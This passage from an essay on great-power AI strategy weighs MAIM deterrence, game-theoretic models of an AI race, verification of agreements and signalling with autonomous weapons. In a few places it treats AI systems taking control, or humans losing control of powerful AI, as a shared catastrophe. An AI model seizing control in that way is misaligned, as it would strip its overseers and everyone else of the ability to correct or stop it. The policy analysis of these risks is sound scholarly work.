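MAIM is also a recommendation to preserve this situation. Governments would tell each other which projects they consider threatening, build data centres far from cities, accept inspections and avoid heavy fortification. Delaney adds that a government that wanted MAIM to work should not adopt the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals could monitor its AI projects and use a cyberattack where they might otherwise need a missile.

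### What the threat has to achieve

Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 100 to the leading state, and a bid that a rival stops is worth nothing. Restraint, meaning slower development alongside the rival, is worth 40. To stop a bid, the rival must notice it in time, be willing to act, and succeed. If each step has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the rival stops the bid about 73 percent of the time. The bid's expected value is then about 27, less than the 40 from restraint, so the leader does better by holding back.

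| Change to the example | A bid is worth | Restraint is worth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 40 | Restraint |
| Each chance is 80 percent | 49 | 40 | Bid |
| Sabotage only delays the bid, which is still worth 30 | 49 | 40 | Bid |
| Sabotage delays the bid, and wider attacks cost the leader 20 | 34 | 40 | Restraint |
| The rival has a 50 percent chance of wrecking the leader's AI even if it holds back | 27 | 20 | Bid |

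Deterrence therefore requires that the rival can tell whether the target has crossed the red line, that the rival's threatened action would work and be worth carrying out, and that the target expects to be spared if it complies. Nuclear deterrence meets these conditions differently.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible red line | A missile launch is a single, obvious event | Progress is gradual and partly hidden in software |
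| Threat that works | A few surviving warheads can destroy cities | A damaged project can start again elsewhere |
| Threat worth carrying out | Retaliation comes too late to prevent the harm | Sabotage could prevent the harm, but starts the fighting |
| Safety for a state that complies | It only has to refrain from launching | It keeps the computers and skills that its rival fears |

Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, where the attack comes before the weapon exists. They also argue that MAIM has to hold only for some years, until states can reach an agreement that inspectors can verify. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects MAIM just because it involves no retaliation. But a threat to attack early still has to meet all four conditions, and the first is harder to meet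 than in the nuclear case.

### Seeing the red line

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at the start of a recursion. Wildeford and Delaney reply that a state could approach that line in steps so small that no single one would justify an attack. AI already does part of the research at the leading companies, so a foreign government would have to judge from outside when the remaining human contribution had stopped mattering.

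MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that this line comes very late, because a rival may have little time to respond once thousands of AI researchers are at work. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI.) Drawing the line earlier, at the ability to do such research, is also difficult. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, and even its developers cannot predict exactly what it will be able to do. Its abilities can grow after training, as engineers give it better tools.

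Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would be long enough to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Governments can clarify a vague line through regular talks and, if those fail, through small acts of sabotage.

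This seems right about lines in general, but a state that draws a vague line must still know roughly what its rival is doing. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, makes this its main objection. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms may matter just as much. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Work spread over many laboratories is even harder to follow.

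Mistakes would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is making a bid, and that spies report 90 percent of real bids but also mistake ordinary work for a bid 20 percent of the time. Two out of every three alarms would then be false. A government that waited for more evidence would make fewer mistaken attacks but might act too late. Its rival would know that false alarms were common, and might strike first because it expected to be attacked by mistake.

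Inspections could reduce errors, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat requires a red line that the threatening state can already monitor, and monitoring it may require inspections. A state could get around the problem by threatening assets unrelated to AI until its rival let inspectors in, but the rival would probably treat this as blackmail.

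The US government does not seem to have settled the matter either. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security was still urging it to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI (CNAS, 2026).

### Whether sabotage would work

Engineers closely monitor the training of a large model and save copies as they go. If they notice that someone has corrupted it, they can return to an earlier copy, so MIRI expects the attack to do little more than delay them. Destroying hardware through a cyberattack is harder. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI chips of different designs, run by different companies in different places, would be a harder target, and operators who noticed an attack could turn off the power.

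Missiles would do more lasting damage, but they would have to hit many targets. In an early critique of MAIM, published in March 2025, the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr restates this argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Developers could also spread training over many sites, although Delaney notes that computing is still very concentrated and that protecting it would take a lot of time and money.

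Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't end a project. A state determined to race would have to divert money from research to protection. It might also choose less risky methods if rivals tied their threats specifically to recursion. If it kept going despite repeated warnings and minor attacks, others would learn how hostile its intentions were.

These benefits are real, but they amount to slowing a race, which is less than MAIM's name implies. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. In the worked example, a threat that would only delay a bid does not deter it unless the rival also threatens wider attacks. MIRI reaches the same conclusion and warns that adding such attacks would make MAIM far more dangerous. Sabotage alone probably cannot stop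 a project, so the threat would have to include attacks at the top of the escalation ladder, where general war is most likely.

### Whether the threat is worth carrying out

Nuclear retaliation would not bring back the cities already lost, so a rival may doubt that it would happen. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explains that even a small chance of nuclear use deters because the weapons are so destructive. A state has a clearer motive for sabotage, since it could still prevent the harm, but would have to worry about what might follow.

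Wildeford and Delaney point out that America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of threat to show that vague red lines can deter. But if American threats protect the power grid from Chinese hackers, they probably also protect the data centres that must stay exposed for MAIM to work.

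Threats to retaliate are weaker against small attacks. If the United States answered sabotage by damaging Chinese AI to the same extent, China might welcome the exchange if it was losing the race. Mueller compares this to giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen. To deter China, the United States would have to threaten something worse, but it is hard to believe that it would carry out such a threat over a corrupted training run.

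Secrecy also protects the saboteur. A nuclear power must know who attacked it before it can retaliate, but Hendrycks and Khoja observe that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, since a developer loses its project whoever is responsible. But secrecy makes sabotage harder to use as a warning. If engineers mistake an attack for a software fault, their government does not learn that it has crossed a rival's red line. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may also be too small to achieve much.

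Delaney estimates the probability of each step, starting with the 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happened, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent. These figures are one analyst's judgments, but they show that a predicted sequence of events can be unlikely even when each step is more likely than not.

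The RAND critique warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would create this danger, and that MAIM would at least give it some structure. They add that without the option of sabotage, a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might turn to outright preventive war. They are right that the commitment problem exists whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. But under MAIM, governments would also prepare attacks and leave their own projects exposed, which could make a frightened government quicker to strike.

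### Whether restraint would bring safety

A threat deters only if the target expects to be better off complying. In the nuclear case, a state complies by not launching its missiles, and its rival then has little reason to attack. A state that gave up a bid for AI dominance would still have its data centres, researchers and saved models. Its rival might sabotage them anyway, either because it suspected that the work was continuing in secret or to gain an advantage.

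According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND critics also argued that stopping would leave a state about as badly off as being attacked, since it would lose its AI programme either way. In the worked example, restraint would then be worth nothing, and the threat of sabotage alone could not deter a bid that had any chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they want to deter particular methods, above all recursion, so a state that complied could keep most of the benefits of AI. This is a good answer if outsiders can tell recursion from ordinary development, but otherwise a state that complies remains under suspicion.

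The threatening state's own conduct also matters. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotages American projects while continuing its own. If China accepted the same limits, Washington could more easily present a slowdown as a bargain rather than a surrender. Such a deal would still need inspections, because each side would gain by cheating first. Hendrycks and Khoja think that rivals are unlikely to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that vulnerability to sabotage would give them one.

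### Earlier limits, resilience and mutual restraint

MIRI would keep the threat but draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that frontier AI requires. Both are easier to see and disrupt than a change in how a laboratory does its research. But states would give up many of the benefits of advanced AI, at least for a time, so restraint would be worth less to them and the threat would have to be correspondingly stronger.

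In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take the opposite approach and try to make attacks pointless. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Their priority is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible for later leaders, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They draw on the Cold War, when, as Mazarr explains, stability came from each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike. Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses this logic by making the first strike the foundation of the system.

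Resilience has limits because a defender must build it in advance, while an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Mueller also warns that making success unlikely does not deter an attack that costs almost nothing. Suppose a state values keeping its rival from pulling ahead at 60. A cyberattack with a 5 percent chance of achieving this has an expected value of 3, so the state will try it if the expected cost, including any retaliation, is only 1.

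Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, combines resilience with restraint. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate against shared dangers such as AI-designed biological weapons. The United States would also gather better intelligence and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. Delaney suggests, among other things, building the promise into the technology by training American AI systems never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to create a system without this rule, but doubts that Washington would restrict itself that much.

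This strategy relies on a forecast of how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers the chance of total domination. The main dangers would then be accidents and misuse, which sabotaging a rival would do little to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja expect recursion to produce the kind of leap that Mazarr thinks unlikely. If they are right, a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep as that leap approached, which is also when the promise would matter most.

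Resilience would also remove one reason for the leader to hold back. In the worked example, if better protection cut the chance of stopping a bid from 73 to 30 percent, the bid would be worth 70, far more than restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic. Mueller accepts that protection conflicts with reassuring rivals here, but notes that most ways of protecting data centres add little to a state's power to attack.

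Whether that is reassuring depends on what the AI in the data centres can do. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, a rival could tolerate well-protected American data centres because it would still be safe from conquest, but if he is wrong, protecting them would only shorten the time in which an attack could work. The Rideout strategy's measures against an opponent's new weapons therefore matter as much as protecting data centres, and China would need similar measures before it could safely let the United States pull ahead.

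## Game models of the AI race and state self-interest

A government that threatens sabotage assumes that its rival would otherwise want to race. Several game theorists have asked whether racing would be in the rival's interest even if nobody tried to stop it. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides, such as people losing control of a powerful AI system.

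### How the risk of disaster changes the game

Suppose two states each choose between racing to build advanced AI and holding back to develop it more slowly and carefully. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 6. A state that races alone gets 10 and leaves the other with 1. If both race, each gets 4. A disaster leaves each with −20, whoever caused it. The table gives one state's expected payoff.

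| Risk of disaster | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 1 | 4 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 20 percent if anyone races | 6 | 4 | −3.2 | −0.8 | Stag Hunt |
| 20 percent with one racer, 40 percent with two | 6 | 4 | −3.2 | −5.6 | Holding back is always best |

With no risk, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both states race and get 4 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back. A 20 percent risk cuts the value of racing alone to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is less than 6, so a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. If it expects the rival to race, it should race, because racing yields −0.8 and holding back yields −3.2. In the last row, the second racer adds so much risk that holding back is better even against a rival that races.

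The Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt when the risk passes about 13 percent. Above that level, holding back makes sense only if a state is confident enough that its rival will hold back too, and the confidence it needs falls as the risk rises. The state must be at least 84 percent sure at a 15 percent risk, 55 percent sure at a 20 percent risk, and 30 percent sure at a 30 percent risk. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) also argues, without calculating a threshold, that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

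Babic and Wong, in Fortune (2026), think the real competition already looks more like a Stag Hunt than a race. In their version, the stag, or reward for cooperating, is partly the gains from trade and partly the avoidance of mistakes, such as escalation caused by one side overestimating a threat. They may be right, but they assume payoffs that a supporter of racing would dispute.

At the other extreme, the race may pose no dilemma. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that both sides may prefer a race to a joint pause if the gain from winning exceeds the loss from losing and disaster is very unlikely. In the table, a riskless race would then be worth more than 6 to each state, perhaps because it would bring the benefits of AI sooner.

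### Cutting precautions to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) was the first formal model of an AI race. Its teams choose only how many precautions to take, and precautions slow them down. They cannot choose to stay out of the race.

Suppose full precautions would set a team back by one unit of progress, and the leader is 0.3 units ahead. The chance of a safe result equals the winner's level of precautions. A rival that considers losing as bad as a disaster will drop all its precautions if that lets it win. The leader can then take only 30 percent of full precautions without falling behind, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

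If losing is only half as bad, the leader can raise its precautions to 60 percent. To overtake it, the rival would have to cut its precautions to 30 percent, which would give it a 30 percent chance of a prize worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60 percent chance of a second place worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of 0.3, so the rival gains nothing by overtaking. Less hostility between the teams therefore lowers the chance of disaster to 40 percent, even though the technology and the gap between the teams are the same.

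In this model, teams are more dangerous when they know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows how much safety to give up. Better information about a rival can also add to the danger in preventive war.

### When the prize outweighs the risk

In a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) object that the 2016 model leaves out why states invest in a race at all. In their own model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives safety less priority. Exactly one will build AGI and get *A*, while the other gets *B*. Two countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to come first, but a country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, the expected harm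 from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. Both countries know and agree on all these values.

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *c* is larger than the left side, Abraham and colleagues call the game a coordination game, and its payoffs have the same order as those of a Stag Hunt. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the left side is 0.3 × 80 = 24.

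| Expected cost *c* | Both baseline | Accelerate alone | Baseline alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 74 | 26 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 30 |

Even if *c* were enormous, each country would still accelerate if it expected the other to, because one accelerating country already brings the full cost and a second adds nothing to it. Abraham and colleagues list this among the model's limitations. In the example, if a second accelerating country added more than 24 to the expected cost, each country would do best to keep to the baseline whatever its rival did.

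In their second model, the race runs over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn ordinary returns from AI. They agree to keep to the baseline, and if either cheats, both accelerate from then on. In the example with *c* at 10, suppose that a round without AGI earns each country 3 if both keep the agreement and 2 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 5. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 87 and breaking it is worth 73. If the chance is 50 percent, keeping it is worth 63 and breaking it is worth 65.5. The agreement fails once the chance passes about 40 percent.

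An agreement can work while AGI is some way off and collapse as AGI gets closer, even if neither government's goals change. The RAND model keeps the chance of AGI arriving the same in every round. If governments expect that chance to rise, they may anticipate the collapse and cheat earlier.

Repeated play does not help in every model. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma played once between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone) is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds possible "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and possible preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when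 the model also includes accumulating dangers to everyone, such as misuse and the spread of AGI to other actors.

Fearon's caveat about repeated games may reconcile the two RAND studies, because a country with a wonder weapon might leave its victim unable to punish it.

### When the size of the disaster drops out

Many people expect that a bad enough disaster would frighten states into restraint. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. The model starts when two states are already racing and each must decide whether to deploy its AI first. The AI is worth *V* if it turns out to be safe, which has probability π. Deploying it costs the leader *I*. The other state, the follower, gets a share *S* of the value. A disaster costs each of them *D*. The expected payoffs are:

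- leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The disaster term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines. When a state compares leading with following, the term cancels.

Suppose *V* is 50, π is 0.8, *I* is 10, *D* is 200 and the follower gets nothing. Leading is worth 40 − 40 − 10 = −10, and following is worth −40. The state deploys its AI even though it expects a net loss, because following would be worse. If the disaster were twice as bad, leading would be worth −50 and following −80, which is still a difference of 30 in favor of leading.

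In this example, a state prefers leading to following whenever *V* is above 12.5, but deployment is worth more than nothing only when *V* is above 62.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the suicide region. Doubling *D* raises the upper threshold to 112.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse disaster makes the region larger. The probability of disaster does affect the lower threshold, because an AI that fails brings no prize. If π fell to 0.4, that threshold would rise to 25.

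Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive. A state that waits in the AI race cannot expect the same, because a disaster for its rival would also be a disaster for it.

Fear of disaster can even speed up the race. Suppose each government believes that its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. With *D* at 200, deploying first then seems to prevent an expected loss of 0.1 × 200 = 20. This amount, which Tan calls the saviour premium, is more than the cost of deployment here, so each government would want to deploy first even if the AI were worth nothing to it. A larger *D* makes the premium larger. Both governments can reason this way at once, though they cannot both be right about whose AI is safer.

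The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that a state that waits always sees its rival deploy. If neither deployed, each would get 0 in the example, which is better than −10. Two states that trusted each other to wait would therefore both wait, and the game would be a Stag Hunt again. Tan accepts that the RAND report is about the choice before a race begins, and treats a rival's acceleration as the default once the race is under way. "Suicide region" is therefore a good name for what happens after states stop trusting each other to wait, but the model cannot show that they must lose that trust.

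Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. A state or company could post money in advance and lose it if it deployed an AI without an independent safety certificate. The liability would have to be 2*D*, or 400 in the example, to match the full social cost. Tan admits that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe, but thinks a smaller sum would still help.

The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower about 44 percent of it would eliminate the suicide region. But a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could break this promise as easily as any other.

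In Tan's model of the race, inspections help early on, when they can show the leading state that it has time for more safety work. Near the end they can do harm, because a state that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. It models two states that each either race to superintelligence or pause to make it safe. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. The other variables are the gap between the states' capabilities, the winner's advantage, the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and the harm from losing control of it, *C*, relative to a value of 1 for a safe win.

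In a simplified example, two equal states compete for a prize worth 1, which the winner keeps entirely. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning, so a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each. A state that races alone is sure to win unless catastrophe strikes (a 15% chance, with a loss of *C*). Racing alone is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so a state that expects its rival to pause should also pause if *C* is above about 2.3. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, a joint pause would be worth 0.65 and the threshold would fall to about 1.3.

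The full model has four regions, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. If *C* is high enough, both states pause whatever the other does. If it is low, both race. The two worlds in between are a Stag Hunt and a lopsided world in which the leading state pauses and the lagging one tries to overtake it. The danger of a race is greatest when the states are nearly level, because a small cut in precautions could then decide the winner. A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, because a state that cuts its precautions may gain nothing.

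An article in Lawfare draws the opposite conclusion about close races. It argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the two sides are, because they could then reach transformative AI at about the same time and keep the present balance of power. The two claims are compatible, because both a truce and cheating on it are worth more to each rival when they are level.

The assumption that a pause removes all risk favours a moratorium. If superintelligence built after a pause still had a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the threshold in the simplified example would rise from 2.3 to 3.75. The 15 percent figure for racing is also uncertain. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes, and they acknowledge that such forecasts are unreliable.

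They also accept that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but argue that it is growing because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until someone could show that it was safe and controllable. Both are weak evidence of what leaders in Washington or Beijing believe, and neither is evidence of how much loss those leaders would accept to avoid coming second.

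### Which assumptions divide the models

| Model | Will the rival race? | Does a second racer add risk? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Yes, nobody can stay out | Yes, by making the leader cut precautions | A closer race is more dangerous |
| Abraham and colleagues | It depends on the payoffs | No | Prisoner's Dilemma or Stag Hunt |
| Tan | Yes, the race has begun | No | The size of the disaster does not matter |
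| Roussel and colleagues | It depends on the payoffs | Yes | Both pause if the disaster looks bad enough |

The last two models give different results because of the two middle columns. The effect is visible in the opening game if the disaster is made a hundred times worse, at −2,000. With a 20 percent risk whenever anyone races, a state facing a restrained rival gets 6 by holding back and −392 by racing. Against a rival that races, it gets −399.2 by holding back and −396.8 by racing, so racing is still better by 2.4, as it was when the disaster was worth −20. But if a second racer raises the risk to 40 percent, joining the race yields −797.6, and holding back is better by almost 400.

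The prospect of a terrible disaster deters a state from racing if it expects its rival to hold back. If it expects its rival to race, that prospect deters it only when its own racing would make the disaster more likely.

That seems plausible if accidents can happen in either country's laboratories. Two projects that each had an independent 20 percent chance of causing a disaster would together have a 36 percent chance, and in the opening game, holding back is the best response to a racing rival whenever the combined chance is above 30 percent. But if the first success ended the race, only one system could ever cause a disaster. A second racer would then add risk only by hurrying the first or by winning with worse precautions.

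The pressure to race also depends on the value of second place. In the opening game, a state left behind gets 1 if there is no disaster. If Fearon is right that a secure nuclear force would protect it, second place might be worth 5. At a 20 percent risk, holding back against a racer would then be worth 0.8 × 5 − 4 = 0, better than the −0.8 from racing. Holding back would be best whatever the rival did, even if a second racer added no risk. The measures that Frelinger and Mueller recommend for surviving a rival's breakthrough would also raise the value of second place, so they could reduce the pressure to race as well as the damage from losing.

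### The arguments for racing and for restraint

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the argument for racing before criticizing it. Supporters of racing assume that AGI is possible soon, that controlling it first would give a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing or will race. Many add that faster progress brings the benefits of AI sooner. Some also argue that safety researchers need advanced AI systems, both to study and to help with the research, so slowing down might not improve safety much.

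Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a race would increase five dangers: AI systems could take control, the winner could misuse its power, a rival could start a preventive war, rapid change could break down social institutions, or people could gradually hand over power to AI without intending to. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to answer the others. If racing added an independent 5 percent chance of each, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent, enough to turn the opening Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. However, not all of these dangers are shared losses, because a government that expects to win will not count its own domination of others as a disaster.

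They also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate everyone else, and they argue that a government should not treat its rival's choice as fixed. Suppose a state in the Stag Hunt version of the opening game thinks its rival has a 50 percent chance of holding back. Racing is worth 1.6 and holding back 1.4, so the state should race. But if the rival would notice and react, racing might cut that chance to 20 percent. Racing would then be worth only 0.16, and the state should hold back.

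Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. On the numbers used here, mutual restraint is rational for both once the risk is high enough, but whether restraint is rational for one state acting alone depends on what it expects the other to do.

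The best case for racing starts from that uncertainty. Its supporters can accept that AGI is dangerous and that both sides would be better off going slowly, but they argue that the rival will not slow down and that nobody could verify a promise to do so. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said on television that "we don't have trust and we can't verify," as reported in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He added that China had already rejected a slowdown. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, similarly warned that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. If they are right about China, Tan's algebra applies and American restraint would prevent no disaster. The saviour premium strengthens the argument for anyone who also thinks American developers are more careful.

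A rival may also have good reason to refuse a deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any agreement on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place. In the opening game, suppose joint restraint is worth only 3 to China because it freezes an American lead. Racing alone is worth 4 at a 20 percent risk, so China would race even if it were certain the United States would hold back. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. A threat could work by making the race worth less than 3 to China, but an offer that made restraint worth more than 4 could also work.

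The critics' argument is strong against a unilateral pause, but against an agreement it depends on their second claim, that nobody could check whether China was complying. All these models also treat a country as one player that can tell its companies how fast to develop AI, which makes compliance look simpler than it is.

### Verification when military and civilian AI look alike

Slow detection can ruin an agreement that both sides want. Suppose two states play the riskless version of the opening game repeatedly, collecting the payoffs each round, and stop cooperating for good once either catches the other cheating. If cheating is noticed after one round, neither state gains by cheating as long as the chance that the game ends after any given round is below 33 percent. If noticing takes two rounds, that chance must be below 18 percent, and if it takes five, below 8 percent. Inspectors therefore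 have to detect cheating quickly when a decisive breakthrough could end the game at any time.

Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why verifying arms control agreements is unusually difficult for AI. Much nuclear technology is confined to a small part of the economy and has visible facilities, so inspectors can check it without seeing most of a country's industry. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, and civilian AI runs throughout the economy, so inspectors with enough access to catch violations would also learn military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe say that AI therefore falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, in which states may refuse the necessary inspections even if both want the agreement to succeed.

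A cartel of leading states and companies would first try to make military AI easier to recognise, and leave limits on AI itself for later. It would set common standards for military systems, such as watermarks that inspectors can verify, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for compliant products, help with the cost of compliance and shut other suppliers out of valuable markets.

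The cartel could allow some agreements that are not possible now, such as a limit on AI in particular weapons. It would do less about the race itself, because a civilian laboratory could build AGI while following every rule about military systems, and its government could later use the result for military purposes. A state that planned to cheat would also have little reason to label its weapons honestly.

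Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*. They argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Rules that covered the most advanced projects, whatever their purpose, would remove the need to distinguish military from civilian work, and there are far fewer such projects than ordinary uses of AI. But both governments would have to let inspectors into their companies' most valuable laboratories, the kind of intrusion Vaynman and Volpe expect them to resist.

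## How AI changes signals of resolve and restraint

Governments that refuse each other's inspectors have to judge intentions from words and actions. In a crisis, a state may want to convince its rival that it would fight. A state close to building advanced AI may want to convince the same rival that it would not use its new power to dominate. Costly signals can serve both purposes, but AI changes how costly and how convincing they are.

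### Cheap threats against a weak rival

Autonomous weapons find and attack targets without a person supervising each strike, so a state can use them while risking few of its own soldiers. In *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, Sterbenz and Trager (2019) ask whether a threat can still show resolve when the state risks so little by carrying it out. Part of their evidence comes from remotely piloted drones, which the United States used in 568 strikes between 2002 and 2015 without losing a pilot.

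Their answer depends on how much damage the rival could do in return. They call a challenger resolved if *pv* > *c*, where *p* is its chance of winning, *v* is the value it places on what is in dispute, and *c* is its cost of war. The challenger's cost of war is much lower than its target's in an unequal relationship and similar in an equal one.

Suppose a strong state has a 0.8 chance of winning a war that would cost it 40. It will fight only for something it values at more than 50. If the target gives way to any state that seems resolved, a bluffer that values the prize at 49 would accept a cost of almost 49 to appear resolved. A signal must therefore cost about 50 to screen out every bluffer. If autonomous weapons cut the cost of war to 8, and the target knows this, the state will fight for anything it values at more than 10, so a signal costing about 10 is enough. For this reason, Sterbenz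 and Trager reject the view that such weapons necessarily make resolve harder to show.

By the same calculation, more disputes are now worth a war to the strong state, namely those it values at between 10 and 50. Sterbenz and Trager suggest that drones may help explain American involvement in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen, which most people attribute to the War on Terror. They leave this for later research to test.

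A lower cost of war also narrows the bargaining range. If A's cost in the original bargaining example fell from 10 to 2, the range would shrink from 50–70 to 58–70, leaving B less room for error in judging what A would accept.

### The signals a strong state loses

States have often shown resolve by moving troops and ships towards a crisis. When machines can do the same job for much less, the move costs too little for other states to learn much from it about how far the government would go in a larger war. The government could still send soldiers, but Sterbenz and Trager expect leaders to consider this excessive for a minor dispute. In theory a leader could show resolve by burning money instead, but Sterbenz and Trager point out that no leader has been willing to.

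Private diplomacy works less well as a substitute when the state making demands is very strong. A private demand is often believable because it risks prompting the other side to arm, find allies or strike first. A very strong state has little to fear from these responses, so its demands are weaker evidence of its resolve. Political scientists call this problem Goliath's Curse.

States can still signal resolve through their reputations. A state that has carried out its past threats is easier to believe, and it has a reputation to lose by backing down. Suppose the strong state in the example threatens war over something it values at only 9. Fighting would be worth 0.8 × 9 − 8 = −0.8, so it would rather back down. But if backing down would damage its reputation by 3, it will fight. The target may also refuse to concede because it wants to look firm to others. Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect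 greater reliance on reputation to cause some wars that neither side wanted, although it also helps states communicate what they would fight for.

### Great powers and a third country

Great powers can meet these conditions when they confront each other over a weaker state. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023 and published in July 2026, models such a confrontation. It finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving an attacker's chances of winning, lowering the war's economic cost, or increasing the political benefits of fighting.

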